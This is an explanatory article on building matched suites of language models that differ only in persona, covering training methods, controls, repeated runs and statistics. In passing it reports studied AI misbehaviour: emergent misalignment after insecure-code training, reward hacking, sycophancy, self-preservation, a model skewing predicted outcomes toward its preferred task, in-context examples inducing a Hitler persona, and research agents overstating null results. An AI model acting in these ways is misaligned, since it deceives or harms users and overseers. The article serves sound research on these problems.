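# Matched suites of AI models with different personas: how to build them and measure what personality changes

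## What a matched suite of personas is for

A matched suite of personas is a set of language models built from the same starting model that differ, as far as possible, only in character. One model might be blunt and another anxious, while both can recall the same facts and do arithmetic equally well. Researchers give every model the same tasks and look for differences in behaviour that the persona can explain.

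Comparisons between ordinary AI assistants cannot isolate character in this way. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) compared eighteen models and found that the best were converging in abstract and causal reasoning but still differed in behaviour related to alignment, meaning how far a system acts as its developers and users intend. Those differences may not come from character, because commercial assistants also differ in size, training data, skill and the instructions that each company places in front of every conversation. If one assistant recommends a safe investment and another a risky one, the second may have a bolder character, but it may equally have misread the figures, or the first may have been instructed by its company to be cautious. *More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem, that each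 output reflects a model's abilities, instructions and underlying preferences at once.

Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture on how developers shape the personality of models, includes a small example of a suite. Several versions of one open model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer a user who asks where to buy steroids. The unmodified model declines in one sentence. A sarcastic version jokes that the user must be planning to become the next Schwarzenegger, and a poetic one talks about rivers carving stone. All of them decline, so for this one question, at least, the persona changed how the model answered but not its decision. Researchers can use a suite to find out whether that holds for harder decisions.

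### Persona, trait, capability and propensity

A *persona* is the character a model speaks and acts as, including its traits, values and manner. One example is the cheerful helper on a phone company's website. A *trait* is one dimension of a persona, which can go up or down. Agreeableness, for example, is a trait. A very agreeable diner who is served cold soup eats it and thanks the waiter.

*Capability* is what a model can do when it tries. A driver who can park in a tight space still has that capability on days when she takes the bus. *Propensity* is what a model tends to do when it has several options. Two equally skilled drivers can differ in propensity if one brakes at an amber light and the other speeds up.

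A matched suite is meant to vary models' propensities through their personas while holding their capabilities constant. The two can be hard to separate. A model playing a scatterbrained character may get sums wrong that it could do correctly in another role, and its lower test score will then look like a loss of capability.

### How a model becomes an assistant, and how its character changes

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, a stage called *pretraining*. *The Persona Selection Model*, a 2026 paper by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of the AI company Anthropic, points out how much this prediction requires. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a model needs a method for multiplying. To continue a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, it needs some representation of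 his motives. Pretraining therefore gives the model both its skills and its stock of characters.

A pretrained model will continue any text, including a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant. Developers then train it further on such dialogues, so that the assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate and less often harmful. This is called *post-training*, and it produces the chat model that people use. Nearly all the suites built so far start from a chat model. "Base model" usually means a model that has had only pretraining, but Liu and colleagues use "Base" for the unmodified chat model from which they make their variants.

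There are several ways to give a chat model a different persona. The lightest is a *system prompt*, a block of instructions placed before the conversation, such as a request to answer as a stern tutor. *Few-shot examples* are sample exchanges placed in the prompt for the model to continue in the same style. Marks and colleagues describe an early assistant that ran on a pretrained model with fourteen such conversations placed before the user's request. Neither method changes the model itself.

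*Supervised fine-tuning* does alter it. The builder collects replies written in the desired character and trains the model to predict them. *Preference training* uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The common form in persona work is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(c) / π₀(c)) − log(π(r) / π₀(r)) ] )

Here c is the chosen reply and r the rejected one. π(c) is the probability that the model under training gives to the chosen reply, and π₀(c) is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move away from the starting model. The loss falls when the model favours c over r more strongly than the starting model did. Training on thousands of prompts, with a warm reply as c and a curt reply as r, makes the model warmer.

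Builders usually train an *adapter* instead of changing all of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The most common type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the scaled product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a large weight matrix W, so that the model computes with W + s·BA. Training changes only B and A. Setting the scale s to zero restores the starting model, and increasing it strengthens the effect. In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026), the adapters had 10 to 31 million trainable parameters, or 0.13% to 0.38% of the models' parameters. Adapters suit a matched suite because its members share everything else, though even a small adapter can change behaviour a lot.

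*Steering* adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it writes, without any training. Lambert ranks prompting, steering and training in that order by effect and effort, and says prompting works surprisingly well but is not stable.

### Two vocabularies for traits

Suites need names for the traits they vary, and most have borrowed them from human psychology. The Big Five model describes personality along five continuous dimensions:

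- openness: curiosity and a taste for new ideas
- conscientiousness: order and follow-through
- extraversion: sociability and energy
- agreeableness: trust and consideration for others
- neuroticism: proneness to worry and distress

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) sorts people into sixteen types by four either-or preferences. Persona research uses the preference between Thinking and Feeling most often. Liu and colleagues define Thinking as emphasising logic and consistency, and Feeling as emphasising personal values and the interests of the people involved.

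Psychologists regard the MBTI as a weaker instrument than the Big Five. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* (Tshimula, Galekwa and Chikhaoui, 2026) reviews their objections. When people retook the test after five weeks, only 47% got the same four letters, and agreement on any single letter ranged from 61% to 78%. Splitting continuous traits into two categories loses information, and Big Five questionnaires predict life outcomes better than MBTI-type instruments do. The MBTI and the Big Five do overlap. *The Correlation between the MBTI-Based Personality Analysis of Anime Characters* summarises McCrae and Costa's 1989 finding that Feeling correlates with agreeableness, so Thinking and Feeling models probably differ in something close to agreeableness.

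It is less clear how much of this criticism applies to language models. The retest figures concern people whose type was unknown beforehand, whereas the builder of a suite picks the type and trains towards it. The evidence for the Big Five also comes from people. *Persona Cartography: Charting Language Model Personality* gave Llama 3.1 8B a questionnaire of 72 forced-choice questions at the end of 2,500 simulated conversations and looked for the dimensions that best accounted for the answers. It found four, which it named tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. These only partly reappeared in other models. The Big Five is the better-founded of the two, but nobody has shown that its five dimensions are the natural ones for a language model.

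### Reasons for isolating character

Marks and colleagues make the most developed argument that character matters. In their *persona selection model*, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant's traits are then "a key determiner" of how the product behaves. If they are right, changing only the persona should change behaviour across many tasks, in directions a reader could guess from the character description.

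Marks and colleagues cite models that were trained to write insecure code on simple programming tasks and then expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to programming. Training on essentially the same code did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. They attribute the difference to the character each set of examples implies, since a programmer who adds flaws unasked is probably malicious or incompetent, while one who adds them on request is following instructions. They also cite research that found patterns of activity inside models corresponding to traits such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth). Prompts and training both appear to work through these patterns.

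The paper leaves open how complete its account is. The views it considers range from a language model being a neutral engine that runs the Assistant as a simulation to the underlying model having aims of its own and wearing the Assistant as a mask. One of its experiments fits poorly with the purest version of the neutral-engine view, because the Assistant's preferences affected text that was not the Assistant's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the *user's* side of a conversation in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model prefers and one it avoids. It gave 88% probability to the result that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Its pretrained counterpart stayed near even odds across many variants of the set-up.

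Much of the evidence from training is also indirect evidence of what character does, because the models were trained on code or medical advice and their character changed as a by-product. A matched suite sets the character first and then measures the behaviour, which is a more direct test of the claim that character determines behaviour.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* gives a second reason. The Center, a research organisation concerned with severe suffering that advanced AI might cause, defines latent personas as "collections of correlated propensities". It worries that developers can train a model only in a limited range of situations and must hope that good behaviour extends to the rest. Some propensities are also hard to train directly. Teaching a model never to *reward hack* (score well by exploiting a flaw in the task), for example, requires tasks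 without flaws, which are difficult to make. If propensities are correlated, training the ones that are easy to supervise may also instil the others. The same reasoning applies to traits such as spite or sadism, which the Center wants to understand before they appear in powerful systems.

A suite can test whether traits are correlated, because researchers can raise one trait and measure which others change. In *Persona Cartography*, each adapter shifted its own Big Five trait more than the rest, but the traits were not fully independent. This is mild evidence that traits come in bundles, and it also makes it harder to build two members that differ in only one trait.

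The Center on Long-Term Risk lists objections to its own research programme. Goals and beliefs would determine every action of a perfectly rational agent, so its character would make no difference. Very heavy optimisation might produce the same useful habits in any system, whatever its initial persona. The personas of future systems might also be too alien for human trait words to describe. The Center calls the research something of a bet that the first powerful systems will resemble present ones. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* discusses a related objection, that commercial competition will erase the effects of any choices developers make about character now.

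*Concrete research ideas on AI personas*, the Center's companion list of projects, credits Sam Marks with the hope that capabilities might carry across personas while propensities do not. A developer could then teach a model skills under a "misaligned" persona and use it only under an aligned one, which would have the skills without the bad habits.

A matched suite can test this in two steps. The first, easier step is to check whether members score alike on tasks with correct answers but choose differently where no answer is correct. If they don't, the hope becomes doubtful. The second step is to teach one persona something new and look for it in another. Separate copies of a model won't work for this, because training one copy doesn't change the others. The personas have to share weights, for instance as removable adapters on one model. The builder attaches the first adapter, trains a new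 skill into the shared weights, swaps in the second adapter, and measures both the skill and the habits.

Results on the easier step depend on what counts as a capability. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) found that personas shifted instruction-following scores at every model size. On reasoning tests, the effect was largest in models with 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion. Reasoning seems like something that might carry across personas. Following instructions may be partly a propensity, since a contrary character can understand an instruction and ignore it.

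### What exists so far

Researchers have built partial suites on open-weight models of roughly 3 to 32 billion parameters. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trained eleven personas into each of three models, and Liu and colleagues made Thinking and Feeling variants of four models. The suite in *Persona Cartography* has one adapter to raise each Big Five trait and another to lower it, plus a control member. It covers models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, though the fullest measurements are on an 8-billion-parameter model. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) compares several character descriptions on Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B and includes a persona unrelated to risk as a control. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) trains versions of a single 7-billion-parameter model on rival ethical theories, such as consequentialism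 and deontology.

Nobody appears to have published a suite of personas trained on a frontier model. Companies that make these models do train their character, but Lambert notes that most of this work was still unpublished as of mid-2026. The closest work is *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), which prompts GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash to play different customers of an assistant, rather than the assistant itself. With all three models, simulated users who put comfort first were more satisfied with a home assistant than those who wanted its devices to run for less time. So prompted personas steer the judgements of frontier models, but this is little evidence of how an assistant with a different character would behave.

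The gap matters because results from small models may not hold for large ones. In the comments on *A list of research directions in character training*, a post by researchers at the group Aether, one commenter doubts that results from a 7-billion-parameter model without step-by-step reasoning would extend to frontier models for this kind of work. The commenter suggests finding a clear effect in a large model first and then testing how well it reproduces in smaller ones, whereas the field has so far had to start with small models.

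## Designing the comparison: personas, controls and repeats

Before training anything, the builder of a suite has to choose the personas, which members to compare, and how many times to train each one. These choices limit what any later analysis can show. For example, if the suite has no control member, the builder can't use statistics to work out how one would have behaved.

### Choosing the personas

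The simplest suite has two members, one very high and one very low on a single trait. For agreeableness, one member is very agreeable and the other very disagreeable, and their persona descriptions have the same length and format. If the two behave differently, agreeableness is the most likely reason.

A trait's high and low poles are rarely the same distance from the starting model. Chat models are already fairly polite, organised and curious, which leaves little room to raise those traits. In *Persona Cartography* (2026), the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B scored 2 for openness on a scale from −4 to 4, so an adapter could raise it by at most 2 points but lower it by up to 6. An unreviewed project record, *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)*, repeats part of that work on the smaller Qwen3.5-4B and measures each shift as a share of the room available. Even on that measure,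 the shifts were unequal. The adapter that raised agreeableness used 60% of its available room, and the one that lowered it used 36%. For openness, the figures were 68% and 23%. These percentages are unreliable because they come from one training run per pole and 24 test prompts, but a builder shouldn't assume that the low member mirrors the high one.

A quick trial can show which traits change in response to prompts. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which maps the characters a model can take on, used a frontier model to write pairs of system prompts for each of 240 traits, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. A scoring system then rated the replies from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept a trait only if enough of its pairs produced scores at least 50 points apart. Candidate traits can also come from outside the Big Five. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes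 the high and low ends of 53 traits, including 17 for models that act as clinicians and 9 for models that carry out tasks as agents. A builder who wants to know how a medical assistant behaves may learn more from one of the clinician traits than from extraversion.

Whole characters are closer to what companies sell, but they make it harder to tell which trait caused a result. A bank's assistant might be formal, patient and careful with money. If it recommends the safe investment more often than a breezy, informal character does, the cause could be its carefulness, its formality or any other difference between the descriptions. Adding detail may also make characters less distinct. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) gave models descriptions of people and measured how far apart the personas lay in the model's internal activity. The descriptions began with only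 age and gender, then added education, decision style and background. In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance fell from 14.38 at the first level of detail to 9.79 at the fourth and 5.41 at the fifth. Personas that are closer in internal activity may not behave more alike, and longer prompts may simply have more in common. Still, the result favours starting with short descriptions and adding detail only if it makes the members behave more distinctly.

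A compromise is to cross two traits. Combining agreeable or disagreeable with anxious or calm gives four members, which lets the builder test whether agreeableness has the same effect in an anxious character as in a calm one. *Persona Cartography* reports that adapters for different traits combine roughly additively, which would let a builder predict the combinations without testing them. The project behind the Qwen replication trained more than a hundred single-trait adapters, and its unpublished draft, *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* (2026), reports that the behavioural effects of mixtures are not additive. Neither result establishes whether effects will add in a new suite, so it is safer to build and test the combined members.

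### Traits discovered from behaviour

Builders can also derive the traits from the model's own behaviour. The four factors in *Persona Cartography* came from a procedure that psychologists use on people, with the 2,500 simulated conversations in place of respondents. In each 15-turn conversation, the simulated user had one of 25 character types and followed one of 100 scripts, which put the assistant in many different situations. The model answered all 72 questions after every conversation, giving 180,000 answers in total.

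Factor analysis finds a small number of dimensions, or factors, that explain most of the correlations among such answers. Suppose that when the assistant claims after a conversation that it offers next steps unasked, it also tends to claim that it raises problems the user has not mentioned. A single factor, something like initiative, could account for both claims. The researchers used a version of the analysis that lets factors correlate with one another. Answers to questions on the same factor were fairly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha (on which 1 is perfect consistency) between 0.72 and 0.87.

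The researchers then trained one adapter to raise initiative, the factor that explained the most variation, and another to lower it. The first worked as intended, but the second was weaker and less specific, and both reduced epistemic caution. So a trait derived from the model's own behaviour isn't necessarily easier to isolate than one taken from human psychology.

The dimensions also depend on what researchers analyse. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) studied a model's internal representations of 385 trait scales and found two main dimensions, social warmth and intellectual competence. The Qwen project analysed the weights of its adapters, and *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* reports that none of the factors matched a Big Five trait closely enough to meet the usual standard. Yet when the project trained ten adapters on Big Five descriptions, nine lay closest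 to the expected factor, according to *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)*. Questionnaire results also cannot include a trait that none of the 72 questions touches. For a first suite, the Big Five are probably the better choice, because readers know what the names mean and other suites have used them.

### Circular persona descriptions

Suppose a builder describes an agreeable persona as "warm, considerate and quick to apologise", then finds that this model apologises more than the others in the suite when a user wrongly corrects it. This result is circular because the builder told the model to apologise, so the experiment tested whether the model follows its description. If the description had stopped at "warm and considerate", the same result would be informative, because nobody told the model that warm characters apologise for mistakes they haven't made.

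Real persona descriptions can overlap with what a test measures in ways that are easy to miss. *Persona Cartography* trains each persona from a *constitution*, a short list of first-person statements about the character. One statement for low conscientiousness describes the assistant as unprepared and ineffective, so a member trained on it could do poorly on an exam simply because it is following the description. The description of agreeableness includes trust and compliance, which overlaps with any test of compliance with harmful requests. In that test, however, the less agreeable members complied more, so following the word "compliance" does not explain the result.

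The same problem can enter through the training data. If another model writes the sample replies, it may make the agreeable character apologise constantly even though the description never mentions apologies. A builder who plans to measure apologies should count them in every member's training replies, and either remove them or report the difference.

Some overlap between the persona description and the outcomes will remain, because a trait word summarises behaviour. Researchers can handle this by ranking the outcomes, before running any tests, by how directly they follow from the description. For an agreeable member, a friendly greeting follows directly and belongs in the persona check, the test that the persona took hold. Apologising to a mistaken user follows almost as directly, accepting a poor offer in a negotiation less so, and choosing a cautious investment least of all. An effect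 on investments would therefore reveal more about what the persona does than an effect on greetings.

Another safeguard is to add a member trained directly on the behaviour. *When Personas Become Self-Relevant* examines self-preservation, meaning behaviour that protects a model's own continued operation. It trains one member on a persona of "functional detachment" and another on generic material against self-preservation, without that persona. If the two behave alike, the persona may only be an indirect way of giving the same instruction. If the detached member changes in situations where the other does not, the persona has had an effect beyond that of direct training.

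### Three ways to subtract

Once the members exist, the builder measures a behaviour in each one and calculates the differences. How to interpret a difference depends on what is being compared, because the building procedure can change behaviour regardless of the persona (the *pipeline effect*). For example, training on a few thousand replies written by another model might make any member more apologetic, whatever character the replies express. To measure this effect, the builder puts a *control member* through the same procedure with a neutral persona description.

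In an invented example, researchers measure how often each member apologises to a user whose correction is wrong. The starting model apologises in 20% of conversations, the control member in 31%, the high-agreeableness member in 34% and the low-agreeableness member in 28%.

| Contrast | Result | What it removes | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| High minus starting model | 34 − 20 = 14 points | The starting model's own tendency to apologise | The trait effect and the pipeline effect together |
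| High minus control member | 34 − 31 = 3 points | The starting model's tendency and the pipeline effect | The effect of raising the trait |
| High minus low | 34 − 28 = 6 points | The same, provided the pipeline effect is equal at both poles | The effect of moving from the low pole to the high pole |

Of the high-agreeableness member's 14-point rise in wrongful apologies, 11 points (31 − 20) come from the pipeline and 3 from the trait. Without the control member, the researchers would attribute all 14 points to agreeableness. The low member's results also suggest a pipeline effect, because it apologises 8 points more often than the starting model. When the high and low members both differ from the starting model in the same direction, the pipeline is a likely cause.

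High minus low has the attraction of needing no control member, but it rests on a condition. Write S for the starting model's rate, P for the pipeline effect on each member and T for the trait effect:

high = S + P(high) + T(high)

low = S + P(low) + T(low)

high − low = [T(high) − T(low)] + [P(high) − P(low)]

The last bracket is zero only if the pipeline effect is the same for both members. Suppose the pipeline effect was 14 points for the high member and 8 for the low one, and agreeableness had no effect. The invented results would still be 34% and 28%, and the researchers would wrongly attribute the difference to the trait. Similarly, high minus control requires the pipeline effect to be the same for the high and control members.

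Pipelines can differ between poles for mundane reasons. In the Qwen replication, an automatic filter rejected training replies that contained the text "reply a", which also removed harmless replies with the words "reply and". *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)* reports that the high-neuroticism persona lost 53 of its 500 prompts to this and other filtering, while the high-agreeableness persona lost 7. The builders noticed, generated the missing replies again and trained all ten adapters on the same 436 prompts.

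That replication also showed a shared shift. All eight adapters for traits other than conscientiousness lowered the conscientiousness score, and all eight for traits other than openness lowered the score for intellect, the project's counterpart to openness. The pipeline could be causing this, or the starting model may score so high on both that almost any strong character seems less tidy and thoughtful than the default assistant. Subtracting one pole from the other does not completely remove the shift. Raising agreeableness reduced the conscientiousness score by 26% of the available room, and lowering agreeableness reduced it by 10%, which leaves a difference of 16 percentage points.

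Balanced training material makes equal pipeline effects more plausible. Handa, Wu and colleagues built a dataset for this kind of comparison, with equal numbers of high-trait and low-trait replies, in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*. The choice of tasks also matters, because the arithmetic assumes that effects add up, and they can't when the starting model's rate of a behaviour is near 0% or 100%. If the starting model almost never apologises, a low member has no room to apologise less, and half of the comparison is lost. Tasks on which the starting model's rate is in the middle range avoid this.

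The difference between the high model and the starting model is still useful in practice. A company deciding whether to release a warmer version of its assistant needs to know the total change its customers will see, including whatever the pipeline caused, though it would be wrong to attribute that total to warmth.

### What control members have revealed

*Persona Cartography* reports the clearest real case, a test of how often Llama 3.1 8B apologised after a user wrongly objected to what it had said. The adapter for high agreeableness changed this rate, but the control adapter changed it by almost as much. Little of the change was therefore specific to agreeableness, although a comparison with the starting model alone would have made high agreeableness look like a strong cause of needless apology. The control also affected a second test, in which Gemma 3 27B expressed frustration while attempting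 impossible problems.

The researchers offer two possible explanations. The control's constitution instructed the model not to vary on any of the Big Five traits, and trying to follow that instruction may itself produce a particular character, perhaps a bland and accommodating one. Alternatively, something else in the training procedure may be responsible. An additional control, put through the same steps with ordinary helpful replies and no statement about personality, could help separate these explanations. If it also apologised too much, the more likely cause would be the procedure; otherwise, it would be the neutral constitution.

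For now, builders have to measure the pipeline effect and subtract it from the results, because an attempt to remove it from the adapters themselves failed. The researchers found a direction in the weights that cleanly separated the starting model from all ten trait adapters. They shifted the adapters along it, hoping to remove the pipeline effect, but the adapters lost the traits they were meant to express.

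Controls in related work have not been fully neutral either. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* compares models fine-tuned on insecure code with matched controls fine-tuned on secure code, on two measures called S and R. Insecure training reduced R by 65% on average. In the controls, S stayed close to its original value, but R also fell somewhat. The contrast supports the paper's conclusion that the larger changes are specific to insecure training, but the drop in the controls means that 65% overestimates the effect of the code being insecure.

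A control is useful only if its training was identical. The Qwen project trained 240 control adapters to compare with its 134 trait adapters, but *The null control arms* records that a configuration error gave the controls a different training objective. The trait adapters' objective included an extra term that rewarded imitating the chosen replies, and a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. The controls had neither, so any difference between the groups could have come from the objective. The project describes this as the third time a setting had silently failed to reach the machines doing the training. Comparing the settings each run actually used, rather than the intended ones, would catch such errors.

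A control can use a neutral description or an unrelated persona. A neutral description shows the effect of the procedure itself. An unrelated persona, like the one in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, also shows the effect of acquiring any strong character. If a cautious persona and a persona with no connection to risk both make a model choose safer bets, the content of the cautious description was not the reason. A suite built with prompts also needs controls, and the obvious choice is a neutral system prompt of the same length.

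### Repeating the training

Two models trained on the same persona will behave somewhat differently, because the order of the training examples and the adapter's initial values are random. A difference between one agreeable model and one disagreeable model could therefore come from agreeableness or from this randomness.

Asking each member more questions measures those two members more precisely, but it doesn't solve this, because the claim is about agreeableness. For that claim, each training run counts as one observation, so each persona has a sample of one.

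Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose repeated runs of one persona vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Each run answers 500 new questions and shows the behaviour about 30% of the time. Sampling error from the questions is then √(0.3 × 0.7 / 500), or 2.05 points. The standard error of the difference between two personas, with R runs of each, is

√[ 2 × (3² + 2.05²) / R ]

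This gives 5.1 points for one run per persona and 2.3 for five. The next table adds a design with the same number of questions in a single run. The last column shows the standard error an analyst would get by treating every answer as independent, regardless of run.

| Design for each persona | Actual standard error | Standard error if runs are ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 500 questions | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |
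| 1 run, 2,500 questions | 4.4 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 runs, 500 questions each | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |

Asking five times as many questions barely improves the single-run design, and even an unlimited number would only lower its standard error to 4.2. Extra questions also make it more misleading to ignore the runs in the analysis. If the persona had no effect, an analyst who did so would report a significant difference about 27% of the time with 500 questions and about 57% of the time with 2,500. The correct analysis is to calculate one score for each run, then compare the five scores for one persona with the five for the other.

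These figures also show that the high-minus-low contrast can reduce the number of runs needed. In the apology example, it was 6 points, twice the difference between high and control, with the same amount of noise. Researchers would need about seven runs of each persona to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, and about 24 to detect a 3-point difference.

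The calculation assumes that each run uses new questions. If every run uses the same 500, any peculiarity of that set affects all of them, and more runs won't average it out. But both personas then get equally hard questions, which removes some of the noise from the measured difference between them.

Control members should get extra runs because every persona is compared with them. If a suite has ten personas and a single control run that comes out 3 points too high, all ten personas will look 3 points too low. When k personas share one control, the most efficient way to divide a fixed budget is to give the control √k times as many runs as each persona. With ten personas at five runs each, that means about sixteen control runs.

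Small models make this affordable. The Qwen replication spent less than $10 on its ten adapters, including the training replies and the test answers, although it left out a second training stage that would have cost about $15 per trait. It still trained each adapter only once. A better precedent is persona-shattering-lasr's *20Feb n+ (neuroticism-increasing) LoRA adapters*, a model card on the sharing site Hugging Face that lists four independent reruns of one adapter from different random seeds. The overall size of the weight change was nearly identical in the first two runs listed, at 4.133 and 4.148. This is reassuring about the training, but the runs may still behave differently, because two changes of equal size can have different effects.

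Training again with a new random seed repeats only the last step of building a model. The training replies are also a random sample from the model that wrote them, and the constitution could have been worded in many other ways. Runs that reuse the same replies will therefore understate how much the results would vary if another group built the suite from scratch. If the budget allows, each run should use newly generated replies, and a few should also use a reworded constitution. Prompted suites involve no training, so rewordings take the place of training runs.

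### Fixing the analysis in advance

A suite gives researchers many chances to find an effect by accident. Ten members measured on twelve behaviours give 120 comparisons, and about six of these would pass the usual 5% significance test even if no persona had any effect. Researchers can also choose which contrast to report, so in the apology example they could report 14, 6 or 3 points.

Pre-registration limits this freedom. Before seeing any results, the researchers publish a dated plan that names the main behaviours, the contrast for each, the number of runs and the rules for excluding a failed run. They can still explore everything else, as long as they label it as exploration and retest anything interesting on new runs.

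The plan should also include a correction for the number of comparisons. Holm's method puts the p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance) in order, multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. *Personality in weight space*, another page from the Qwen project, shows the effect. The project trained one model to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored and a matched control on honest solutions, then compared their replies on five personality scales. The largest difference was in conscientiousness, on which the exploiting model scored 0.39 points lower. Its corrected p-value was 0.108, which implies about 0.022 before correction. If the project had measured only conscientiousness, it could have reported that learning to cheat makes a model less conscientious, but it measured five scales, and the page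 concludes that "nothing survives correction".

The comparison used only 24 prompts and could have missed a real difference, so it doesn't show that cheating leaves personality unchanged. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observed AI agents mistakenly treating such results as evidence of no effect. The researchers gave the agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, one of them about personas, and asked the original authors to grade what the agents wrote. Both agents' papers "presented underpowered negative results as substantive findings", and the persona paper received 2 out of 6 overall.

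Researchers can guard against this by deciding in advance the smallest difference that would matter and planning enough runs to detect it. With one run per persona and a standard error of 5.1 points, the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points in each direction. A persona that raises wrongful apologies from 20% to 30% could therefore still show a measured difference of zero.

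## Building the suite with prompts and examples

The easiest suites to build use only example answers or a system prompt, so every member is the same model with different text placed before the task. A new member takes minutes to make, and the method works on commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot change. The hard part is writing the text, because if the agreeable member's text is also longer or shows more knowledge than the disagreeable member's, those differences can affect the results too.

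### Writing a set of examples

A few-shot suite shows the model some questions that a character has already answered, followed by the test question. A builder can make one in five steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of everyday questions, perhaps twenty. None should resemble the tests, or the examples may teach the behaviour that the tests measure.
2. Write a plain answer to each question, then rewrite it in the manner of each persona. Every version should contain the same facts and advice, in the same format and at about the same length.
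3. Keep the questions in the same order for every member.
4. Give the plain answers to the control member. Also run the model with no examples, to see what the examples change regardless of persona.
5. Repeat all of this with other questions and other orders.

In the analysis, a question set is the equivalent of a training run in a trained suite. Four question sets, each in three orders, give twelve prompts per persona, but the three orders of a set have the same content, so the effective sample size is closer to four than to twelve.

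In an invented example, a user asks why their bread dough isn't rising. Each matched answer has 34 words.

| Member | Matched answer | Careless answer |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The likely causes are old yeast or a cold room. Stir a teaspoon of the yeast into warm water with a pinch of sugar. If it does not foam within ten minutes, replace it. | The same |
| Agreeable | That's so frustrating! It's probably old yeast or a cold room. Try stirring a teaspoon of yeast into warm water with a pinch of sugar. No foam in ten minutes? You'll want fresh yeast. | A hundred words of sympathy and advice, which also mention that too much salt slows yeast down |
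| Disagreeable | Probably old yeast or a cold room. Stir a teaspoon of the yeast into warm water with a pinch of sugar. If it hasn't foamed in ten minutes, bin it and stop wasting flour. | Read the packet. |

The careless versions are in character, but they also differ in length, factual content and willingness to help. The agreeable answer is far longer, so the agreeable model will probably write longer answers in the tests, and graders often prefer those. It also contains a fact that the others lack. The disagreeable answer is close to a refusal. If the disagreeable model later turns down more harmful requests, the researchers won't know whether disagreeable characters are more cautious or the examples taught the model not to help.

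Matching responses on length removes a difference that some traits normally produce. An extraverted character who never says more than an introverted one is a little artificial, and the suite won't show any effect that comes from talking more. A builder who cares about that effect can add a version without length matching as a separate member.

In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) produced matched replies on a much larger scale. For each of 10,000 social scenarios, they generated a high-trait and a low-trait reply for every Big Five trait, then compared the lengths of the replies at each level. They also used a classifier, in place of human readers, to test whether the trait was recognisable in such text. When they asked GPT-4o-mini to complete social media posts with a given personality, the classifier identified the intended level only 59% of the time, barely better than guessing.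 Their own generator reached 80%, but the comparison favours it because it was trained on the same collection of Facebook posts as the classifier. Even so, it is worth asking someone to guess the persona behind each example before using it.

Handa and colleagues avoided the matching problem by showing every member the same examples. Their prompt contains labelled answers for all five traits, and a final instruction names the one to adopt, so the members' prompts differ only in that name. On Llama 3 8B, this raised a classifier's extraversion score by 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than a trained adapter did (0.90). Prompting raised agreeableness by only 0.32, compared with 0.95 for the adapter. Because the instruction tells the model which trait to perform, this design can't show what a model would infer from a character's answers alone.

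### How far examples reach

Examples can also change behaviour that none of them mentions. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* had shown that fine-tuning a model on narrow material can change its behaviour far outside that material. Berczi, Kim and colleagues asked in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* whether examples in a prompt could do the same without training.

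Their examples were harmless questions and answers about Hitler's life, such as his birthplace, daily habits and favourite music. The researchers placed a varying number of these before a test question. Five test questions asked for biographical details such as the model's name and year of birth. Another five were unrelated to the examples, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The researchers asked each question 20 times in separate conversations, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

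With about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B answered half of the biographical questions as Hitler, and with 15 it did so almost every time. Its answers to the unrelated questions also got worse. The post's summary gives a fall from about 92 to 53 on a 100-point alignment scale, but its detailed results put the score at 20 to 30 with 32 facts. GPT-4.1 took on the identity almost as readily, but its alignment score only fell to between 70 and 80. Llama's drop was smaller on a broader set of 38 questions, from about 91 to 74.

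The researchers explain the sudden change as an accumulation of evidence about who is speaking. A simplified version of their model is

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b·k

where p is the probability of answering as the persona and k is the number of examples. The starting point a is lower for personas that the model is less inclined to adopt, and b is the evidence that each example adds. Suppose a is −4.2 and b is 0.7, which puts the halfway point at six examples. Then p is 11% after three examples and 94% after ten. A persona with a starting point of −7 reaches halfway only at ten examples. Two members with the same number of examples can therefore hold their personas at very different strengths.

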